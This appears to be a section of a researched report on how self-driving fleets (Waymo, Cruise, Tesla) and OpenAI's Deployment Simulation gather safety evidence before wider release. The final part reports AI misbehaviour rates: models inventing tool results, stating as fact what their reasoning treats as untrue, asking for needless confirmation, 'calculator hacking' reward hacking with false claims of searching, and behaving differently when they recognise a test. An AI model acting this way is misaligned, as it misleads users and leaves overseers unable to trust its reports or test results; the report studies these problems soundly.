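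Waymo said its own monitoring found that first case. NHTSA began investigating because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on the same day, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and later recalled 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient.

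The five November violations could have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that cannot explain two incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining. NHTSA is now looking into whether the fix failed, and most of the violations it is considering happened after Waymo installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

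Both agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before impact. If so, the software may have done better than many drivers would have.

### Three failed fixes on the freeway

Waymo's employees rode on freeways for nearly two years before the public did. On 11 April 2026, five months after public freeway rides began, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. At least one was carrying a passenger (The Washington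 Times, 2026).

Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It recalled 3,871 cars, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

That fix also failed. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo finished another update on 6 November. Three days later, three cars drove into a closure marked with cones, according to the recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates what seems to be the same incident to 5 November, before the update, but the timing in KQED's *‘Hazard to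 Public Safety’* fits 9 November.

At about the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then left freeways in every market and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, though it still had no permanent fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

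A separate recall on the same day did follow a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

The construction problem may not have shown up in the employee stage because relatively few cars were using freeways. But Waymo knew about it by May 2026, so the later failures are harder to excuse. A fix that works at the closures where the last version failed can still fail at the next one, because crews lay out cones differently each time. A reasonable gate would have required the new software to handle many unfamiliar layouts, on a test track or with a safety monitor, before any driverless car returned to the freeway.

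### Cruise's crash on 2 October 2023

Cruise also reported encouraging results in April 2023, saying its cars had 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable environment. But it recalled its software after each of two earlier crashes. In June 2022, the day after Cruise received permission to charge fares, one of its cars turned left in front of an oncoming car, and people in both cars were injured. In March 2023, another ran into the back of an articulated bus after the software mispredicted the bus's movement. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV told the company to halve its active fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

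The crash that ended the service happened under these tighter limits. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove into the intersection while a woman was crossing the far side against her signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her back into it. The Cruise car braked but hit her at almost 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath.

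Then it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

The engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side collision, so it looked for a place to pull over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car. The car stopped the second time only because a wheel was slipping, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

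Pulling over is a good response to many minor collisions, and San Francisco officials had been complaining about driverless cars that blocked streets. But pulling over is dangerous when the software is wrong about what the car has hit. In a 2024 analysis of the crash, Koopman criticised the assumption that a car reaches a safe state simply by following a standard manoeuvre such as pulling over. An attentive human driver would have known something was wrong and would probably have got out to look.

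Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles without discovering the fault. In its recall of 950 cars, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such crash in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. A service with Waymo's current mileage would have had between three and 27 such crashes.

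Low mileage was part of the problem, but the earlier stages could hardly have tested this routine at any mileage. After a collision, a safety monitor takes over from the software, and in shadow mode a human is already driving. The software therefore first has to handle the aftermath of a crash when nobody is in the car to correct it. Cruise could have tested the routine on a track with a dummy under the car, but only if somebody had thought of that situation, so it makes sense to stage many kinds of crashes before removing the monitor, even if each one seems far-fetched.

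### What Cruise told regulators

When Cruise met city, state and federal officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff planned to play the full video without describing what it showed, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and its owner, General Motors. In some of the meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended when the car first stopped.

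The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV everything at the first meeting. On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November.

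Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and found that managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the original collision. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Prosecutors took a harder view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record to NHTSA and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA and $112,500 to the CPUC.

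Cruise changed its software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision, and returned to some cities with safety monitors. Cruise never tested the fix in a driverless service, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

### What a geofence controls

A company can use a geofence and a few rules to hold constant which roads its cars use, how fast they drive and, roughly, the weather they drive in. This makes early results easier to interpret. A company that owns its fleet can also shrink the service area within hours. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on into it. On the same day, Waymo excluded faster roads from its service at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report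 26E026* (2026). When Waymo filed the recall for 3,791 cars in May, it still had no permanent fix, but the restriction had already reduced exposure.

Extrapolating from crash rates in one city can greatly underestimate those in another. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

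Conditions inside the boundary can also change for every car at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped in intersections and held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. There were no reports of injuries. Waymo then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, but only another large outage would fully test that change.

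A small fleet would have hidden this problem, which could occur even if every car passed a test at a dark traffic light. If 1,000 cars each need a minute of help once an hour, about 17 people are busy helping them on average, so a staff of 50 seems ample. But if a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes, 200 requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer only a quarter of them. With 100 cars, the same staff would get 20 requests per minute and could easily handle them all.

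Shared software has a similar effect on a smaller scale. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars mispredicted its path. The rule of three requires independent trials, and the seven cars that entered freeway construction lanes on 18 May 2026 were probably not independent. If one confusing layout of cones causes every car that reaches it to fail, seven failures there provide little more information than one, and a month without failures may only mean that the cars met no such layout. A large fleet's mileage therefore overstates how many different situations the fleet has been tested in.

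Regulators can tighten a geofence when they trust the reports they receive. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, but let the company continue on city streets (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). In 2023, it stopped Cruise from driving anywhere in California without a safety monitor. A smaller geofence would not have solved the problem, because the DMV would still have depended on Cruise to report what happened inside it.

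## Tesla's robotaxis: from safety monitors to cars without controls

In June 2025 Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, using its own Model Y cars and a modified version of the FSD software. Taxi passengers do not supervise the car as owners do, so at first Tesla employees sat in the cars to catch the software's mistakes. Tesla then withdrew the employees city by city, and in September 2026 it introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

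### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

The service began with invited riders and about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval, because the agency does not "preapprove" new technology. Tesla answered questions from NHTSA before the launch, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company had asked the agency to keep the answers confidential.

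Late that year, Musk promised that Tesla would keep the monitors, even where no law required them, until it believed it was safe to remove them, according to 4brad's *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions*. Tesla tested cars without monitors in December. In January 2026, it began carrying passengers in "a few" such cars, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla's customers had not yet driven the 10 billion miles that Musk considered necessary for safe unsupervised driving.

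Tesla does not appear to have published how often monitors had to intervene, which would have been the most useful evidence for this step. Outsiders had a rough mileage total and 14 crash reports, and Tesla had redacted the description of the crash in every report.

According to Audacy, the Austin fleet still had fewer than 40 cars in spring 2026, most of them with monitors. In April Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston without monitors (OECD, *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston*, 2026). Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed. Monitors still ride in Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's permit rules.

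Tesla started commercial Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of the car's safety certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The audit examines the technical data behind Tesla's certification and whether Tesla was right to treat some standards as inapplicable to a car without controls, but it does not assess how well the software drives.

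By December, the whole robotaxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced count cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami on 10 December.

### What 380,000 miles can show

In July 2026, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, zero incidents over that distance gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about one incident per 127,000 miles. Whether that limit is good depends on what counts as "notable", which Tesla did not define.

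The table shows how many crashes an average human driver would be expected to have over the same distance, and over the million unsupervised miles that Tesla reported on 3 September. The rates for major and minor collisions are Tesla's own estimates, and the minor-collision rate is as quoted by Fortune (2026). The rate for police-reported crashes comes from TechSpot.

| Type of event | Human rate | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none | Expected in 1 million miles | Chance of none |
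|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major collision | One per 699,000 miles | 0.5 | 58% | 1.4 | 24% |
| Police-reported crash | One per 500,000 miles | 0.8 | 47% | 2.0 | 14% |
| Minor collision | One per 229,000 miles | 1.7 | 19% | 4.4 | 1% |

If "notable" means a major collision, an average driver would have had a better than even chance of matching Tesla's July record. That record rules out only rates above about 5.5 times the human rate. A million miles without a major collision would rule out rates above one per 333,000 miles, which is still about twice the human rate. But according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla gave no detailed safety data with the September figure and did not break it down by city.

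Tesla would need about 2.1 million unsupervised miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have major collisions no more often than human drivers do. A single major collision would raise that to about 3.3 million miles. Both distances are modest for a fleet of this size, so Tesla's data could soon give a meaningful result if the company published it.

It has not done so yet. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not establish whether that included supervised trips or testing before the paid service began. Supervised miles do not belong in this calculation, because a monitor may have prevented collisions that Tesla would otherwise have counted.

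If all 10 million miles were unsupervised and free of major collisions, the ceiling on the major-collision rate would be one per 3.3 million miles, nearly five times better than Tesla's estimate for human drivers. If only 2 million were unsupervised, the ceiling would be one per 667,000 miles, about the same as the human rate. Unsupervised mileage grew by about 17% a week between late July and early September. At that pace it would have reached roughly 8 million by December, so most of the 10 million may well be unsupervised. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the unsupervised total.

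### What "notable" leaves out

Tesla's driverless cars had already been in several crashes when it made the July claim. Motorhead counts three a month in May, June and July from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a website that reproduces these filings, lists five Tesla robotaxi crashes from May and June whose descriptions mention no monitor. None caused a reported injury, and in four of them another vehicle hit a stopped or parked robotaxi. In one of these four, described in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15342*, an SUV reversed into a robotaxi carrying a passenger. It seems fair not to call these crashes notable, but a reader of the claim could easily conclude that there had been none.

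Dangerous driving that does not end in a crash is a more important omission. In August a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla creeping forward, backing up, then driving through a row of plastic posts and continuing the trip, as TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes. According to Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the broadcaster wrote that a Cybercab ran red lights, braked for obstacles that were not there and kept going after reaching the destination. This is one rider's account, but NHTSA is also investigating customers' cars for running red lights, among other faults.

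### The first 17 crashes

Tesla was the only company to redact every crash description it filed for automated vehicles. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the description, the software version, and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, which Electrek lists in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. All involved a Model Y in Austin with a safety monitor on board, and they fall into four groups.

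| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 | Stopped in six cases, otherwise 2 and 6 mph | One minor, with hospital treatment |
| The software hit a fixed or parked object | 5 | 1 to 18 mph | None |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | One minor |
| A dog ran into the road, or a punctured tyre touched a kerb | 2 | 27 and 17 mph | None |

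These descriptions, which Tesla wrote, make the early record look much better than the crash count alone did. In its first month, the service had three crashes within about 7,000 miles, which TechSpot's *Tesla robotaxis crash within days of Austin pilot launch* called an extremely poor record. According to the descriptions, SUVs rear-ended two of the cars and a remote operator was driving the third, so no car hit anything while the software was driving.

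Fortune's widely repeated estimate that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people has a similar weakness. Fortune compared all 14 crashes then on file, over about 800,000 miles, with a human rate of one per 500,000 miles. But the human rate covers crashes reported to the police, and few people would report touching a kerb at 2 mph while parking. NHTSA's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* reports that the automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of crashes across the industry, so raw crash counts partly reflect how other people drive.

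The descriptions don't show that the cars were safe without monitors, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. The five objects the software hit were a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. The collisions did little damage, but failing to notice a thin or low object is a worrying fault in a car that stops where people get in and out.

Electrek reported that Tesla originally listed only property damage for the July crash in which the monitor sought medical care, and added the hospital treatment five months later.

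### Crashes without a driver

Motorhead counts 24 crashes involving driverless robotaxis from May to September 2026, including one that led to hospital treatment. The cars had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September. Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage, but Tesla's mileage figures suggest that the driverless cars' crash rate fell, from about one per 50,000 miles through the end of July (nine crashes) to about one per 100,000 in August and September (15 crashes). With so few crashes, chance could explain the difference.

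The Cybercab had eight crashes on file by mid-November. Four happened in driverless service in Austin, none above 5 mph, and the other four happened with a test driver on board, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026), which reposts Electrek's summary. One of the cars with a test driver hit another car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Another hit an SUV at 11 mph in Lehi, Utah, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). The low-speed incidents Loynds lists include hitting a pothole and driving off a kerb.

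The summaries differ on injuries. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports no injuries in the four driverless crashes, and Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both crashes with injuries involved cars with test drivers. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to hospital treatment, but does not make clear whether anyone was supervising the car. According to AutoPro, Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four test-driver crashes, so the public cannot tell who was at fault.

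Tesla's software may struggle at higher speeds, as Electrek infers from the contrast in speeds, but the crash reports are poor evidence of this. The driverless Cybercabs kept off highways, so they had little opportunity to crash at 53 mph. The reporting rules also differ. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a driverless crash that causes enough property damage, even if nobody is hurt. If a driver is supervising, it must report the crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The data may therefore leave out minor bumps in supervised Cybercabs.

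Remote operators are a newer source of risk. Motorhead counts five crashes with an operator driving remotely, three since Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the software had stopped or could not proceed. In Houston, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395*. According to Brajeshwar's summary in *Tesla Robotaxis involved in two low-speed crashes while under remote teleoperator control*, Tesla has told lawmakers that operators may drive only below 10 mph, which limits the harm they can do.

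Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. A takeover that goes well produces no crash report. An outsider would need to know the total number of takeovers to judge how risky remote driving is. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving.

### Did customers' miles shorten the rollout?

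If customers' data is as useful as Tesla told California it is, the company's software should already drive competently in a new city and need little local testing.

The pace of the rollout gives this some support. Tesla took seven months to go from its first robotaxi rides to its first without a monitor, while Waymo took about two years to do the same in Phoenix. Kothari points out that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles and Tesla needed less than 18 months, if Tesla's figure is comparable. Tesla also opened in Dallas and Houston without monitors, which suggests it expected its lessons from Austin to apply there. The published crashes from those cities give no sign that the software had particular difficulty there. In Dallas, for example, a car backed into a parked robotaxi in an alley, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15808*.

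But Tesla started much later than Waymo, with better computers and neural networks, so it would probably have moved faster even without its customers' data. A company can also expand quickly by requiring less evidence before each stage, so speed alone doesn't show that the software was ready.

Tesla's own precautions suggest that the customer data was not enough. 4brad reported that by late 2025 customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD, yet Tesla still had monitors in Austin and planned to start with them in eight to ten other cities. The clearest evidence comes from highways, where customers drove most of their FSD miles but which the Cybercab still could not use in Austin in September 2026. One rider said this turned a 10-minute trip into a 70-minute one (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). The restriction was sensible because a failure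 at highway speed is more dangerous, but it was still needed after billions of supervised miles.

Some parts of a taxi service rarely come up when customers drive their own Teslas. Owners do not hand a stuck car to a remote operator, and an attentive owner will usually brake before the car backs into a pole. Tesla also seems to have decided that the Cybercab needed its own testing. One of the Cybercab's September crashes with a test driver aboard happened in Tampa, where Tesla was already running Model Ys without monitors.

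Customer data has probably shortened the rollout by helping the software drive competently in many cities, but Tesla still had to learn how to run a car with nobody in it. It is unclear how well this learning carries over to other places, because most of the robotaxis are in Texas and Florida. Kothari attributes this concentration to lighter regulation, but these states also have little snow, so success in Houston is weak evidence that the cars could handle a winter in Boston. Tesla could provide much better evidence by publishing how often monitors or remote staff had to step in during the first weeks in each city. If Houston began at roughly the rate Austin had reached by then, the software did not have to learn Houston from scratch.

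## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new language model will misbehave. OpenAI takes real conversations with its current model, deletes the last reply and has the unreleased model write another. The user never sees the new reply, so it can't harm them. The method is the closest counterpart of shadow mode for language models. Unlike Tesla's silent software, which runs while a customer is driving, it uses conversations that have already ended.

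Developers already test models before release, mostly with prompts they wrote for the purpose or chose because an earlier model had handled them badly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, accept that such tests show how a model handles hard cases. But the tests are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, because they cover only problems somebody thought of and models can often tell a test from a real request.

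### The five steps

The method works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
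4. Fix the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply, and count. If 20 of 200,000 replies contain a certain misbehaviour, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the grader in the fourth step matters because a developer who could redefine misbehaviour after release could make almost any forecast look accurate.

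### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking was the predecessor of GPT-5.4 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model.

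The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. They left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts may therefore not apply to these cases.

GPT-5.4 was the strictest test. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts in a public registry in March 2026, then improved the simulation after the model's release and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the forecasts were blind to the results, although the team made the final versions after release. They made the forecasts for earlier models entirely in hindsight.

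OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all these forecasts. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Forecasts with this error are accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one but not to detect a 20% increase. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

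| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
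| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues also checked whether replay could predict which problems would become more or less common. They compared it with an older OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older test 7 times.

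Five cases account for the gap. Three concern extremism, where the older test had found no failures in any of the models and so could not indicate a change. In the other two, both about violent wrongdoing, it predicted a change in the wrong direction. Replay has a real advantage where every model passes the older test, but 13 cases is a small sample. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

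### The forecast that nothing changes

A much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would do better, but it did so in only 11 of 20 categories, and the overall test gave *p* = 0.66. If the two forecasts were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three.

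The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If *p* now stands for the forecast rate and *q* for the actual rate, both as shares of all replies, the penalty per reply is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) ≈ *p* − *q* ln *p*

when *p* is small. If two forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the one for the more common misbehaviour adds more to the penalty, in proportion to *q*. Two of the most common categories therefore dominated the result. Replay did very well on invented tool results and badly on fabricated facts, and these nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. This is a fair way to score forecasts, but it gives no extra weight to graver harms, which a developer deciding on a release would presumably want.

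Replay did better than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors replay, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong in all 11. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change this much.

Still, a forecast that assumes no change can never reveal a new problem. It would have missed the threefold rise in invented tool results, which replay predicted almost exactly. Replay is therefore useful for detecting new problems, even if it is not more accurate on average.

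The researchers corrected two errors after they had seen the outcomes, and both corrections made replay look worse. In one, GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Before the corrections, the test against the no-change forecast gave *p* = 0.20. The evidence that replay forecasts rates better than the older test also weakened, from *p* = 0.006 to *p* = 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation.

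### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted to reward. GPT-5.1 was the first model to engage in calculator hacking and told users it had searched the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*.

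Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before the real release. But they ran the search in hindsight, after people had already used the model. They call the result limited evidence of the search's sensitivity, because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking, but its forecast for GPT-5.4 was still far too low. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about 85% below GPT-5.2's. The actual rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast.

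After the release of GPT-5.4, the team also searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. It had calculated that such a search could rule out any behaviour that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and at least 10 times in all but about one sample in 200. But the calculation assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least 10 times, and calculator hacking is the only real example that supports this assumption.

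### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the live service faithfully, or because people use the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. They could then split each error into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / replay of GPT-5.2's conversations).

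In the first factor, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay environment. In the second, only the conversations differ.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

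Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search in a replay may not return what it would have returned in the original conversation. Calculator hacking involves the browser tool, so it was probably especially sensitive to such differences.

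Engineers can fix much of this, which is encouraging. But the second factor may have been small only because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, released three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would be as accurate after a large jump in model capability. Rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often by more than between successive models, so the researchers now suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

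OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reduces the effect of environment errors by comparing replays of two models. For harassment, comparing GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 per 100,000 with the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 suggests a large fall. But a replay of GPT-5.2 gave only 37.6, so the two replays together predicted almost no change, which was closer to the actual 13% rise. The comparison works only if the environment distorts both models' rates by about the same factor.

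### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replay is hardest for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task, often through hundreds of actions. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers. OpenAI can't recreate all of those systems as they were. It also can't let an unreleased model act on the live ones, because the model might delete data or leak secrets.

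Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file or contact a server, the second model writes a plausible response. They gave the second model the original agent's actions and results, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tested this setup on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

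To measure realism, the researchers showed a language-model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

That result depends partly on the judge. The researchers had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the judge as they went. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay for GPT-6 Astra, with a judge based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated version won only 42.6% of the time. The judge may have improved, or the simulation may have become less faithful. A more direct check compares how often a replayed model misbehaves with how often it did in reality. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the rates agreed "just about,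 within error bars".

### Whether models mistake a replay for a test

Realism matters because models may behave better when they recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

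Replayed conversations seem to avoid much of this. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label its own conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

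For forecasting, the model should suspect a test equally often in replay and in real use, even if that rate is high. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test were rarer in replay, at 0.007% against 0.018% in real use. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool failures make models suspicious and happen less often in replays without simulated tools. Another reader asked whether the situations that arouse suspicion are also the ones that matter for safety. Most of the misbehaviours occur in fewer than 0.1% of replies, so suspicion could be much more common in those replies without noticeably changing the average.

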